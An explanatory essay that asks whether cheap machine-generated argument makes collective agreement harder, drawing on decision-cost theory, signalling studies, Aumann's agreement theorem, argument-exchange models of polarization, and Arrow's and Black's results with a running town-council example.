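# Does abundant machine-generated argument make collective agreement harder to reach?

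## What makes agreement costly, and what does cheap argument change?

Collective agreement is a group's acceptance of a shared decision or statement, by whatever rule the group uses, from majority vote to unanimity. Committees, parliaments and treaty conferences reach it largely through text. Members write down what they want and why, others check it for errors, and somebody drafts a version that enough members will accept. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now do this writing for any side of a question at almost no cost. An opponent of a housing plan can ask a model for a thousand differently worded objections. The planning office can then ask the same model for one revised plan that answers most of them. More objections should make agreement harder, but a better compromise should make it easier. Which effect is larger depends on which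 part of reaching agreement is difficult and on what the group counts as agreement.

### What counts as agreement

Unanimity requires every member to vote yes, while majority rule requires more than half and binds those who voted no. Many international organisations use a looser test than unanimity and adopt a text if nobody blocks it. *How to Agree Without Agreeing* (van Elteren and Kleshnina, 2026) uses a game-theoretic model to show that a proposal can then pass without any active supporters. A member who dislikes the text may stand aside because blocking it would gain little or put later cooperation at risk. The member least willing to let proposals pass sets the limit on what the group can adopt, regardless of how many others share the objection.

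Van Elteren and Kleshnina also compared 366 working papers submitted to the meetings of the Antarctic Treaty since 1991. The parties adopted 80% of proposals to revise an existing arrangement at the meeting where they first saw them, but only 38% of proposals for something new. Diplomats call a decision consensus when nobody objects to it. In a stronger sense, consensus means that nearly every member accepts the same position, and a lack of recorded objections is poor evidence of that.

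People can also agree on what a dispute is about while still wanting different outcomes. List (2002), in *Two Concepts of Agreement*, called this agreement at a meta-level. For example, the members of a town council might all see a planning fight as a choice between more and less building, and differ only on how much building they want. Meta-level agreement can let a majority vote produce a consistent result.

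A change that helps with one form of agreement can hurt another. Under a no-blocking rule, a new objection that persuades a single member is enough to stop a text, while under majority rule it usually changes nothing. Vague drafting can get a text accepted without changing anyone's opinion. A debate that clarifies what people disagree about may produce meta-agreement while pushing their preferred options further apart.

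### Buchanan and Tullock's trade-off

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock explained why groups do not insist on unanimity. Their chapter "A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions" imagines a person choosing a decision rule before knowing which questions will come up or which side of them they will be on. This person expects two kinds of cost. External costs are the losses from decisions that others take against the person's interests. They fall as the rule requires more people to consent, and reach zero at unanimity, where anyone can block a decision. Decision-making costs are the time and effort of securing agreement, and they rise with the number who must consent. The best rule is the one with the lowest total of the two, and Buchanan and Tullock saw nothing special about setting it at 51%.

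Decision-making costs rise most steeply just before unanimity because of bargaining. In a committee of five, ten different groups of three can form a majority, so if one member asks too much for a vote, the others can turn to somebody else. Unanimity requires all five, so each member has a monopoly on a vote the others need and good reason to hide what he or she would really settle for. Buchanan and Tullock's *The Costs of Decision-Making* uses American zoning as an example. Some municipalities let any 20% of nearby owners block an exception to the zoning rules, so an applicant needs the open or silent consent of 80%, which is much easier to get than everybody's.

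*The Rule of Unanimity* argues that a rational person would always want unanimous consent if deciding took almost no time or effort. A technology that changes how much time and effort deciding takes can therefore change which rule is worth having, as well as how often a group agrees under its current rule.

In their theory of constitutions, Buchanan and Tullock deliberately left out the effort each person spends making up his or her own mind. That simplification was reasonable for their purpose, but it is less so when somebody has to work through hundreds of arguments. The effort of reaching a decision is better split into three parts: producing arguments, reading and checking them, and finding a proposal that enough people accept.

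### A committee of five

Suppose five people must settle a policy by majority vote. Each spends four hours writing a memo, then half an hour reading and checking each of the other four memos. All five then hold three two-hour meetings to look for a version that will pass. Together they spend 60 hours.

Now suppose the members get a chatbot. Each memo takes 15 minutes to write, so each member sends eight. Writing time halves, reading time rises eightfold, and the meetings take as long as before. In a third version, AI also condenses the forty memos into a summary each member can read in two hours, and it drafts a compromise good enough that the members need only one meeting.

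| Hours of work, whole committee | Producing arguments | Reading and checking | Finding a proposal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 20 | 10 | 30 | 60 |
| AI writes memos | 10 | 80 | 30 | 120 |
| AI writes, condenses and drafts | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |

These numbers are invented, but whenever each memo has one writer and several readers, total reading grows faster than total writing as the group grows. If the group doubles from five members to ten and each member writes the same number of memos as before, writing doubles and reading increases four and a half times. Members can choose to read only some of the memos. If they keep to their original ten hours, they will read five of the forty memos and may well agree on schedule, but seven-eighths of the arguments will have had no influence on what they agreed.

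The costs also affect the choice of rule differently. If everyone reads everything, reading takes as long when three must consent as when five must. It therefore adds the same time under either rule and doesn't change which rule is best, though if it takes long enough, the group does better not to decide the matter collectively, as Buchanan and Tullock noted of decision-making costs in general. Finding an acceptable proposal does affect which rule is best, because it gets harder with each additional person who must consent. The next table illustrates this with made-up figures in hours per member, with the cost of being overruled also converted into hours.

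| Members who must consent | Cost of being overruled | Cost of finding a proposal | Sum | Sum if AI cuts the cost of finding a proposal to a third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24 | 3 | 27 | 25 |
| 3 | 14 | 6 | 20 | 16 |
| 4 | 10 | 12 | 22 | 14 |
| 5 | 0 | 36 | 36 | 12 |

AI changes the committee's best rule from a simple majority to unanimity. This assumes that AI helps as much in winning the fifth member's agreement as the third's, which is doubtful. Members spend much of the 36 hours holding out for better terms, and good drafting does little to reduce that time. If the bottom row stays at 36 with AI, the best rule is four out of five.

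### What happens to reading

AI has almost certainly reduced the effort of producing text. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan has collected fifty kinds of interaction in which effort used to limit volume. One example in *AI removes frictions that organizations used to rely on* is a Californian cybersecurity firm where the time to draft a sales email fell from 15 minutes to 45 seconds.

Reports about the work of reading and checking machine-generated text come mostly from the people who do it. *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write* (Stan, 2026) reports that US congressional staff now use chatbots to draft bills, and that the lawyers who must put those bills in order say fixing one takes longer than drafting it. *AI Emails Are Clogging UK Councils And MP Inboxes* (BriefTea), citing The Guardian, reports that, according to lawyers who work for British councils, people used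 to complain in about two pages but now often send 20, and sometimes 200. *Addressing the challenge of AI-generated complaints*, by the law firm CMS, describes complaints to schools that are long, confident and wrong about the law, but that senior teachers must still work through. These are the impressions of overworked recipients, who did not count the hours, but they agree that checking a fluent text that may be wrong takes longer than its length suggests.

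*AI-Augmented Research* (Kuhle 2026) models how readers with limited attention respond as papers become easier to write. The setting is academic publishing, but the model fits any reader with too much to read. A reader can ignore each paper, check it, or trust it unchecked. A correct result is worth *V*, a wrong one does damage *D*, and checking takes attention worth *c*. If the author is right with probability *ρ*, checking beats ignoring when *ρ* is above *c/V*, and beats trusting when *ρ* is below 1 − *c/D*. With *V* = 1, *D* = 2 and *c* = 0.3, readers check authors whose reliability is between 30% and 85%. As papers multiply, attention becomes scarcer and *c* rises. At *c* = 0.5, readers check only authors between 50% and 75%. At two-thirds, they stop checking, trust everyone above 67%, and ignore everyone below.

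In this model, readers check a constant number of papers while the total grows, so the share they check approaches zero. The result reverses if AI reduces the attention needed to check a paper proportionally faster than it reduces the effort needed to write one. The band then widens, and readers return to authors they had ignored. The answer for the committee of five depends mostly on which is falling faster, and Kuhle offers no data on that.

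### Effort as a filter and a signal

The effort of writing a letter used to limit how many arrived, because people who cared little did not bother to write. It also showed how much the writers cared, since someone who spent two hours on a letter thought the matter worth two hours. A hundred such letters represented 200 hours of effort. If each letter takes two minutes with a chatbot, a hundred represent a little over three hours, and the reader cannot tell which kind they have received.

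British MPs' correspondence was growing before AI. In the 1950s and 1960s an MP received 12 to 15 letters a week, while most now get well over 200 emails a day, according to PoliticsHome. People still had to compose the messages they emailed. About half the emails to one Labour MP's office now involve AI in some form, according to *AI-Generated Correspondence Adds to UK Public Bodies’ Workload*, an EconoTimes article that cites The Guardian.

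The best measurements of what happens when writing stops signalling quality come from Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for short jobs and attach a written pitch. Economists since Michael Spence in the 1970s have held that a demanding act reveals a quality only if it is easier for people who have that quality. Tailored pitches seem to have met that condition. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) found that before chatbots spread, a pitch one standard deviation more tailored to the job helped a worker as much as bidding $26 less. Afterwards the advantage fell sharply, and tailoring no longer predicted whether the worker would finish the job. When they simulated the same market with no written signal, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

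In April 2023 the site gave some of its members a tool that wrote their pitches for them. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied more than five million pitches from around that date. The correlation between how well a pitch was tailored and whether the employer replied fell by 52%. It also fell for pitches written without the tool, because employers could not tell which pitches had been written with it.

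Employers turned to workers' reputation scores, whose correlation with replies rose by 22%. Kuhle's readers similarly stop checking papers and rely on the author's name. Reputation may be a poor substitute, since Galdin and Silbert estimate that the characteristics employers could observe, including reputation, accounted for only about 3% of the variation in ability. Still, Cui and colleagues found no change in how many people employers hired or how many jobs were finished. A council or a parliament might likewise keep reaching decisions, while giving more weight to people it already knows.

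Effort was also never an accurate measure of concern, because it favoured people with free time, schooling and a good command of the language. Schneier on Security's *AI-Generated Text Is Overwhelming Institutions* notes that before AI, researchers with money could pay for help with their writing, and those writing in a second language often had to. Some of the letters that now arrive come from people who always cared but could not write them before.

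### Harder or easier

The case that machine-generated argument makes agreement harder depends on writing becoming easier before reading and checking do. Anyone with a chatbot can now produce arguments with little effort, but people still spend hours reading and checking them, and an institution has to choose to build tools that would save that time. Objecting is also easier than reconciling. Where members hold vetoes, an objection has to convince only one of them, while a compromise has to satisfy them all. A member who would once have run out of reasons to refuse can now keep generating them. Because objections take so little effort to write, recipients lose the signal that told them which ones people really meant. If they respond with software to detect machine-written text, they enter what Schneier on Security calls a no-win arms race.

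The case that AI makes agreement easier is that groups were short of acceptable proposals, not arguments. The economist Ronald Coase argued that a polluter and a neighbour could settle their conflict privately if the costs of bargaining were low enough. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, argues that AI is now sharply reducing the costs of finding partners, negotiating with them and enforcing the result. An AI mediator is meant to make acceptable proposals easier to find, by reading members' opinions and drafting statements that the whole group might endorse. Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, goes further in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* and imagines a personal AI agent for every citizen, bargaining with millions of others. Krier also proposes a way to deal with holdouts. Homeowners facing a developer would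 each privately enter the lowest sum they would accept, and software would turn the entries into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, so anyone who exaggerates risks losing the deal. Nobody has tried this at the scale Krier has in mind, and Krier grants that better coordination could also help minorities hold majorities hostage, which would take further rules to prevent.

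## Should hearing more arguments bring people together?

A bargain can end a dispute without changing anyone's beliefs, but argument is supposed to shrink the disagreement itself, as people tell each other what they know. If argument reliably worked this way, a technology that supplies more of it should help groups agree. A theorem supports that hope under strict conditions. When the conditions fail, two reasonable people can hear the same argument and disagree more than before, and readers may learn very little from an argument that anyone can produce. Both problems arise after the arguments are written, so they come on top of the work of reading and checking them.

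### Aumann's theorem

In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) proved that two people must give an event the same probability, even if they have quite different information, when three conditions hold. First, both revise their beliefs by the rules of probability, as Bayesians do. Second, they have the same priors, meaning that they would give every possibility the same probability if neither had learned anything. Third, their current estimates of the event are common knowledge: each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end.

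The common knowledge condition requires more than each person knowing the other's estimate. Aumann gives a case in which one person's estimate is 1/2, the other's is 1/3, and each knows the other's figure. They can continue to disagree because the second person is not sure that the first knows the 1/3 estimate.

Suppose, for example, that two people know nothing about a coin's bias, and each privately sees one toss. The one who saw heads puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, and the one who saw tails puts it at 1/3. Once they share these estimates, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. If neither knows how many tosses the other saw, one exchange may not be enough, because an estimate of 2/3 could come from one toss or from four. They can then keep exchanging revised estimates, and the theorem implies that these will eventually match.

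### How long the conversation takes

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proved in *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005) that two people with the same priors need at most 1/(*δε*²) messages to bring their estimates within *ε* of each other with probability at least 1 − *δ*. For example, they need no more than 64 messages to agree within 25 percentage points with a probability of 75%. This limit doesn't depend on how much they know. Aaronson had expected to find that agreement would often take too long to be practical.

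The proof relies on estimates lying between 0 and 1. Until the two people agree to the required precision, each message raises the average square of the listener's estimate to more than *δε*² above that of the speaker's. This average can't exceed 1, so the process has to stop. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) proves a similar result for people who have beliefs about many quantities and reveal only which action they favour. The number of rounds again does not depend on how many quantities there are.

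These theorems limit the number of messages, but working out what each message implies can take enormous effort. Aaronson also designed a procedure for people with limited computing power, but its running time grows exponentially with 1/(*δ*³*ε*⁶). For the 64-message conversation that expression is about 262,000, so the committee of five could never finish the procedure, even though its members would have almost nothing to write.

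People can also agree without being right. Suppose Ruth and Sam have each seen one of two fair coins, and they want to know whether both show the same face. Each puts the chance at 50%, so they agree immediately, but they would have learned the answer if they had told each other what they saw. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) proves that agreement does bring accuracy when the two sets of information are substitutes, which roughly means that each is less useful to someone who already has the other. When the pieces are only useful together, as with the coins, people need to exchange reasons as well as conclusions.

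### Where the assumptions fail

Aumann noticed that people who respect each other's opinions often disagree about probabilities. He thought this might count against the assumption of equal priors, though not conclusively, because each person might suspect the other of a systematic bias. Aaronson found that long conversations were not the obstacle to agreement, and went further than Aumann by calling the assumption misguided. He gave the example of five-year-olds at Sunday school, whose lessons partly give them a prior rather than update a shared one over all possible religions.

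People who argue with each other do not behave as if they shared a common prior. If Bob puts the chance of an event at 5% and Alice puts it at 90%, the theory implies that Alice should expect Bob's next estimate to average 90%, but hardly anyone enters an argument expecting that.

Honesty is another condition. In Aumann's account, the two people tell each other their estimates and trust each other. A letter that a campaign generated with a chatbot may not reflect anyone's estimate, and its readers may know this. They have to judge the argument by what they believe about its source.

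Ruth and Sam are now on a council that must decide whether a building site is safe from flooding. Both start out thinking there is a 50% chance that it is. A consultant then writes an argument that the site is safe. An independent consultant would write such an argument for 90% of safe sites and 10% of unsafe ones. A consultant hired by the developer would write one for 10% of safe sites and 90% of unsafe ones, because a safe site needs no defence. Ruth is 90% sure that this consultant is independent, while Sam is only 20% sure.

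Ruth puts the chance of seeing the argument at 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% if the site is safe and 18% if it is not, so her belief that it is safe rises to 82%. Sam puts the chances at 26% and 74%, so his belief falls to 26%. The table shows what happens if the consultant writes more arguments, each a separate piece of work.

| Arguments heard | Ruth's belief that the site is safe | Sam's belief | Gap in points |
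|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| One | 82% | 26% | 56 |
| Two | 89% | 21% | 68 |
| Very many | 90% | 20% | 70 |

Neither Ruth nor Sam has made a mistake. Each one's belief settles at the level of their trust in the consultant, so more arguments from the consultant will not bring them closer. Blackwell and Dubins proved that Bayesians who see the same endless stream of evidence come to agree about future events, provided that neither has ruled out what the other thinks possible. The theorem holds for Ruth and Sam, but they agree fully only about what the consultant will write next, which does not help the council.

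*Change My View?* (Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia, 2026) discusses a model in which the same evidence can move people further apart whenever their background beliefs affect how they read it. Its example is the US Senate hearing of September 2018, at which Christine Blasey Ford and the Supreme Court nominee Brett Kavanaugh testified. Before the hearing, 42% of respondents to a Marist poll were unsure whom to believe, 32% believed Ford and 26% believed Kavanaugh. Days later, 22% were unsure, 45% believed Ford and 33% believed Kavanaugh. Among Democrats, 73% believed Ford, and among Republicans, 74% believed Kavanaugh. These figures fit the model, but they would look much the same if respondents had just sided with their party.

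Experiments suggest that people rarely move in opposite directions. *Positive, Small, Homogeneous, and Durable* (Coppock, 2016) reports 20 survey experiments on political persuasion, in which people shifted a little in the direction of the information they received. A draft of *Persuasion in Parallel* (Coppock, 2019) adds that everyone shifts by about the same amount. Sam moved the other way only because he took a defence of the site as a warning. If he had thought that a hired consultant would defend 90% of sites whether or not they were safe, he would have risen to 55% and Ruth to 83%. Coppock's evidence suggests that the typical result is milder still. Both camps move together and the gap between them stays the same, which is better than divergence but brings them no closer to agreement.

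### Talking to similar people

So far Ruth and Sam have heard the same arguments. In most discussions people hear different ones, depending on whom they talk to. The psychologists Eugene Burnstein and Amiram Vinokur built persuasive-arguments theory on this difference. In their account, people form an opinion from the arguments they know on each side. If most members of a group already lean one way, most of the arguments they bring up will support that side. Each member hears some new ones, and the group ends up more extreme than it began. Stasser and Titus (1985) distinguish information that every member already has from information that only one has, and note that Burnstein and Vinokur made a similar distinction. It matters because an argument that everyone knows has already influenced their opinions.

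Other psychologists thought that group members shift because they compare themselves with each other and want to be on the approved side. Burnstein and Vinokur replied, in *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization*, that arguments alone could explain the shift. The two accounts predict opposite outcomes for a group split into two camps of similar size. Comparison should drive the camps apart, while exchanging arguments should bring them together, since each camp has arguments the other lacks. *Depolarization of attitudes in groups* describes two experiments with 455 students that created such groups. The camps converged strongly, and this effect was much larger than the usual drift to extremes. Convergence was weaker on popular topics, presumably because the students had already heard most of the arguments.

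The outcome then depends on whether the camps talk to each other. In *Differentiation without Distancing*, Mäs and Flache (2013) turned the theory into a computer simulation. Each of 20 simulated people bases an opinion on six arguments from a pool of 20 for and 20 against. At each step, one person picks a partner, adopts one of the partner's arguments and, if it is new, forgets an old one. Nobody dislikes anyone or tries to be different. The only complication is homophily, the tendency to talk to people with similar opinions.

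With weak homophily, every run ended in consensus. At a moderate level, one run in 500 ended with two camps at opposite extremes, and the share of such runs rose steadily as homophily increased further. In another run, with 100 people and very strong homophily, everyone started exactly neutral, with five arguments for and five against. Chance pushed some people slightly one way and some the other. They then found like-minded partners, who gave them more arguments for the side they already leaned toward. After about 30,000 exchanges, almost everyone was at one extreme or the other.

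Mäs and Flache also tested the idea on 96 people in groups of eight, who discussed where to put a leisure centre between two imaginary towns. Each participant started with three arguments, two of them for the same town. They exchanged arguments first with three people who leaned the same way and then with four who leaned the other way. Polarization, measured as the standard deviation of the distances between pairs of opinions on a 100-point scale, rose by about 1.7 points with each like-minded exchange and fell by about 2.7 with each mixed one. When participants could see each other's opinions but not their arguments, like-minded contact had no significant effect.

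The design made the first result easier to get. Everyone who leaned towards one town had the same single argument for the other town, so a like-minded partner could never offer a new objection. Mäs and Flache also dropped six of their 18 sessions because too many participants did not lean the way the arguments were meant to push them. The experiment shows that the mechanism can work on real people, but gives little evidence of how often it does.

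The simulation also gives a rough idea of how a larger supply of arguments would affect polarization. Like-minded people can make each other more extreme only if the pool of arguments is much larger than the number each person can keep in mind. Otherwise they already know the same arguments and have nothing to add. Polarization was also stronger when people kept fewer arguments in mind. A chatbot enlarges the pool without changing how much people remember, so it should help like-minded groups become more extreme. However, Mäs and Flache varied the size of the pool in their model and found no size at which the population stayed split under weak homophily, when people mix with those who disagree. A chatbot that mostly gave its users arguments for their own side would be like a like-minded partner who always had new arguments, and experiments on AI advice test whether chatbots behave that way.

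Mixing people with different views may not be enough if they weigh arguments unfairly. *Biased processing and opinion polarization* (Banisch and Shamon, 2022) reports an experiment on energy policy in which people strongly favoured arguments that matched their existing attitude. When the researchers added this bias to a model of argument exchange, a weak bias made groups decide faster, but a strong one left them permanently split, even without homophily (the tendency to interact with like-minded people). With some homophily, much less bias was enough to produce conflict.

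The content of the exchange also matters. Freeborn and colleagues analysed discussions on Change My View, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and publicly acknowledge any reply that changes it. Replies that conceded a point or showed empathy were more likely to succeed, while direct challenges were less likely to. Replies that used logic and evidence, the most common approach, were also slightly less likely to succeed. People may save their strongest evidence for the most stubborn posters, so this does not prove that evidence backfires. But it does not support the idea that persuasion on the forum was held back by a lack of reasoned argument.

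### What an argument is worth

Hearing a good argument for a claim is evidence that it is true only if true claims have good arguments made for them more often than false ones do. Suppose somebody comes up with a good argument for 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. A listener who thinks a claim is 50% likely to be true should then move to 80% after hearing a good argument for it, because 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.8.

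Now suppose anyone can search for arguments with almost no effort, and a good one turns up for 99% of true claims but also for 90% of false ones. Hearing a good argument should then move the listener from 50% only to 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.90), or about 52%. Even if the argument is word for word the same as before, it is much weaker evidence, because the listener would probably have heard something equally good if the claim were false. Tailored job pitches lost their value to employers on Freelancer.com in much the same way.

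In the first situation, the argument is four times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. In the second, it is only 1.1 times as likely. A reader in the second situation therefore has to read about 15 arguments to get as much evidence as one provides in the first, since 1.1 multiplied by itself 15 times is just over 4. Those 15 must also be independent of each other, which is unlikely if they all came from the same model.

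When a thorough search finds no good argument for a claim, that failure is now stronger evidence against the claim. Belief in it should fall from 50% to 9%, whereas under the old conditions it would have fallen only to 20%. Such failures will not happen often, because the search now finds a good argument for nine in ten false claims.

The effect depends largely on whether listeners notice that arguments have become weaker evidence. Suppose Ruth and Sam both start at 50%, and each hears one machine-generated argument, Ruth for the claim and Sam against it. If they give it as much weight as arguments used to warrant, Ruth goes to 80% and Sam to 20%. If they discount it properly, they end up at 52% and 48%. Proper discounting keeps people from diverging because of whichever arguments they happen to hear, but it also keeps them from being persuaded. A sceptic at 20% would once have moved to 50%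 on hearing a good argument from the other side, and should now move to less than 22%. A group that begins divided will therefore stay divided, even though its members are right to barely change their minds.

### Refusing to listen

Taken to its limit, this reasoning implies ignoring arguments altogether. The blogger Scott Alexander described such a policy in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, an essay first published in 2013. Alexander had read Immanuel Velikovsky, whose books rewrite ancient history, and found the case obviously correct. The rebuttals then seemed just as obviously correct, as did the rebuttals to those. Alexander went on to read other cranks, whose theories were equally convincing but contradicted one another, so at least some of the convincing arguments had to be wrong. Alexander concluded that a layman's sense of being convinced was worthless in this field, and decided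 to believe the professors even when someone offered a brilliant new argument.

Alexander defends this as correct Bayesian reasoning. If false arguments sound exactly as convincing as true ones, hearing a convincing argument is no evidence for its conclusion, and the listener should keep their existing belief. He means the policy for subjects where arguments have often been deceptive and the listener can't judge them, and he still trusts his own reasoning on most other subjects. Doctors follow an organised version of the policy when they ignore exciting new studies, many of which are wrong, until institutions have evaluated them.

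Alexander accepts that only people who take strange arguments seriously can discover that something basic is wrong. If everybody adopted his policy, a mistaken consensus could last indefinitely. A divided group has a further problem, because the policy is to reject whatever sounds weird, and what sounds weird depends on where people grew up. Alexander points out that in some circles it sounds odd to say that astrology doesn't work. People will agree without reading anything if they defer to the same experts. If they don't, they are in the same position as Ruth and Sam with their consultant.

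### Facts that people can check

The best reply to all this is that some arguments can be judged without knowing who made them or how easily. Finding two numbers that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can check that 83 × 97 works, whether the answer came from a mathematician, a chatbot or a liar.

An imperfect check can still help. Suppose the town keeps a record of past floods that shows no flooding for 95% of safe sites and only 5% of unsafe ones. Ruth and Sam, at 82% and 26% after the consultant's first argument, look up the site and find no floods. If the record is independent of the consultant, Ruth moves to 99% and Sam to 87%. This one check cuts the gap from 56 points to 12, which no number of further arguments from the consultant could do. Finding out who paid the consultant would help nearly as much, because it would resolve the disagreement that caused the gap.

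This works only if people check the record. If that takes a day and forty other arguments are waiting, Ruth and Sam may never get to it. As in Kuhle's model, the outcome depends on whether checking arguments gets easier more quickly than writing them does.

Checking each fact also does not correct for how somebody chose the facts. An advocate with unlimited patience can search a thousand true statements for the ten that help, and all ten will pass the check. The reader still has the original problem, because the advocate would have found ten supporting facts for a false claim too. The flood record avoids this problem because the town keeps one for every site and decided what to put in it before anyone wanted to build. An opponent who supplies the missing facts can also help, if competition between persuaders is fair enough to produce such an opponent.

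Even a perfect record would only show Ruth and Sam whether the site floods. They could agree on that and still want different numbers of houses on it.

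## What does social choice theory say about argument and agreement?

Ruth and Sam now agree that the site does not flood, and a third councillor, Uma, joins them to decide how many houses to allow there. The options are none, 50 or 200. Ruth wants to keep the field, but would accept 50 houses over 200. Sam wants 50, but would take 200 over none because the town is short of homes. Uma wants 200, because an estate of that size would pay for a new school. Her second choice is none, because 50 houses would crowd the existing school without paying for another.

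| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | None | 50 | 200 |
| Sam | 50 | 200 | None |
| Uma | 200 | None | 50 |

Ruth and Uma prefer no houses to 50, Ruth and Sam prefer 50 to 200, and Sam and Uma prefer 200 to none. Whatever the council chooses, two of its three members would rather have something else. In the 18th century, the French mathematician Condorcet described this kind of cycle, in which the majority's preferences are inconsistent even though each member's ranking is consistent. The result depends on the order of voting. If the chair puts two options to a vote and then sets the winner against the third, the third always wins.

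The three councillors have heard each other out but still lack a proposal that will stay accepted, so their difficulty is not in writing or checking arguments. Whether more argument would help them find such a proposal is a question for social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences or judgments into collective decisions.

### Arrow's theorem

Changing the voting rule would not solve the problem in general. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no rule for combining people's rankings into one group ranking can meet five conditions at once. The rule should work whatever rankings people have. It should produce a consistent ranking, without cycles. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group should too. The group's ranking of two options should depend only on how its members rank those two. Finally, no single member should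 always get their way.

Majority voting fails because it can produce cycles. A points system, with two points for a first choice and one for a second, avoids them, but a member who moves one option up or down can reverse how the group ranks the other two. *Democratic Deliberation and Social Choice* (List, 2017) concludes that no rule is best for every purpose, so a group has to decide which of Arrow's conditions it can do without. The same is true of the voting rules inside some AI mediators. The political scientist William Riker drew a harsher conclusion in 1982, that voting cannot reveal a "will of the people" if the outcome depends on the rule and the order of votes.

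Discussion might still help by changing how people rank the options before they vote. If their rankings have enough in common, majority voting satisfies all of Arrow's other conditions.

### Putting the options on one line

The economist Duncan Black had shown in 1948 that majority voting can avoid such a cycle if people judge the options on one shared scale, such as the number of homes. Suppose Uma learns that the county will build the new school whatever the council decides. She now cares only about how many homes the town gets, so she ranks 200 first, 50 second and none last. Sam and Uma prefer 50 homes to none, and Ruth and Sam prefer 50 to 200, so there is no longer a cycle and 50 wins in any order of voting.

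The three councillors now have single-peaked preferences, which means that when the options are placed on a line from none to 200, each councillor likes an option less the further it is from their favourite in either direction. Uma's old ranking was not single-peaked, because she liked both ends better than the middle. Black proved that when an odd number of voters have single-peaked preferences, the median voter's favourite beats or ties with every other option. The median voter, here Sam, has as many voters on one side as on the other.

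The councillors still have three different favourites and are no closer to agreeing on how many houses they want. Not every councillor has to fit the line, either. List cites studies in which majority decisions were likely to be consistent when only 75% of voters, or even fewer, fit it.

### What happened in deliberative polls

John Dryzek and Christian List argued in *Social choice theory and deliberative democracy* (2003) that discussion can create the conditions for consistent voting by producing meta-agreement, a shared view of what the dispute is about. *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) illustrates this with power stations. People discussing energy might first realise that they are trading cost against the environment. They then learn that coal is cheap and dirty, gas is cleaner but more expensive, and wind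 is the cleanest and most expensive, which puts the three in order. Each person then picks a favourite and ranks the others by how close they are to it, so somebody who puts wind first should put gas second and coal last.

List and colleagues tested the idea on nine deliberative polls covering thirteen issues. The organisers of a deliberative poll interview a random sample of the public, send them balanced briefing materials and invite them to a weekend of discussion. Participants talk in small groups with neutral moderators, question panels of competing experts, and then answer the original questions again. Six of the polls were about electricity in Texas. The other three were about the British monarchy, Australia's head of state, and two local issues in New Haven, Connecticut.

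For each issue, the researchers looked for the line that fitted the most participants and calculated the share who fitted it. The council of three scored two-thirds at first, the lowest possible score with three options and no ties, and 100% after Uma changed her mind. The next table gives the average scores in the polls.

| Public attention before the poll | Issues | Share fitting one line before | Share afterwards |
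|---|---|---|---|
| Little (Texas energy policies, sharing property tax in New Haven) | 7 | 49% | 63% |
| Some (the goals of Texas energy policy) | 3 | 31% | 42% |
| A lot (the British monarchy, Australia's head of state, New Haven's airport) | 3 | 75% | 74% |

The issues in the bottom row had only three options each, which left less room for improvement, but the pattern remained after a rough adjustment for this. The largest increase, from 52% to 80%, was on sharing property tax between towns, where the options run naturally from full local control to compulsory sharing. The share also rose more among participants who did well on factual questions at the end (15 percentage points) than among the rest (5 points). On the three prominent issues, it rose by 8 points in the better-informed group and fell by 11 in the other.

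On nine of the thirteen issues, two randomly chosen participants were less likely to share a first choice after the weekend than before it. In one Texas poll, the chance of a shared first choice fell from 54% to 28%, while the share of people whose preferences fitted one line rose from 37% to 50%.

A before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes, but the New Haven poll also included an experiment that helps to do so. Half the participants discussed the airport first and half discussed the tax first. In each half, most or all of the increase on the tax question came around the time that half discussed the tax. The polls are therefore fairly good evidence that a well-run weekend of deliberation lines up people's preferences. They are weaker evidence that it prevents cycles, because on all thirteen issues some option could beat or tie with every rival before anybody deliberated.

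Riker accepted that a shared view of the political dimension would prevent cycles, but expected people to share one only on "issues of minor importance". List and colleagues reply that many important issues get little attention. Still, the polls showed no overall gain in shared views of the dimension on prominent issues, which campaigners will presumably target with most of their machine-written arguments.

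### Does meta-agreement ask for too much?

Ottonelli and Porello (2012), in *On the elusive notion of meta-agreement*, argue that meta-agreement can be harder to reach than agreement on the outcome. If everyone judged power stations only by how clean they were, and agreed on the facts, everyone would rank them the same way. So to disagree along a single line, people have to accept two values, such as productivity and fairness, and agree that more of one means less of the other. They also have to mean the same thing by both words and agree on how much of each value every option offers. People can support the same policy without agreeing on any of this. For example, feminists and liberals with different ideas of equality have backed gender quotas.

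Ottonelli and Porello also worry that meta-agreement turns people who care about different things into opponents. Ruth may love the field and have nothing against new homes, but once the council describes the choice as fields against homes, she becomes the opponent of everyone who wants a house.

This criticism disputes how preferences are supposed to line up, but not the measured increase. People's rankings can fit a line even if they don't think in terms of it, as List had already pointed out in 2002, and some people may just copy the rankings of politicians they trust. The stronger effect among well-informed participants suggests that learning played a part. We cannot tell from the rankings alone whether participants had also come to see the issue in the same way.

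### How a new argument can bring the cycle back

With 50 houses about to win, Ruth has a reason to look for an issue that divides Sam and Uma. She points out that 50 houses are too few to support a bus service, so every new household would drive. An estate of 200 would get a bus, and an empty field would add no cars. Sam doesn't care about traffic, but Uma does, so she goes back to ranking 200 first, none second and 50 last. This restores the cycle, and if the council now holds a single vote between 50 houses and none, Ruth wins with Uma's support.

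Ruth won by adding a second dimension, traffic, on which the compromise is the worst option. Nobody values the field more than before. Sam could then call another vote, between none and 200, which he and Uma would win.

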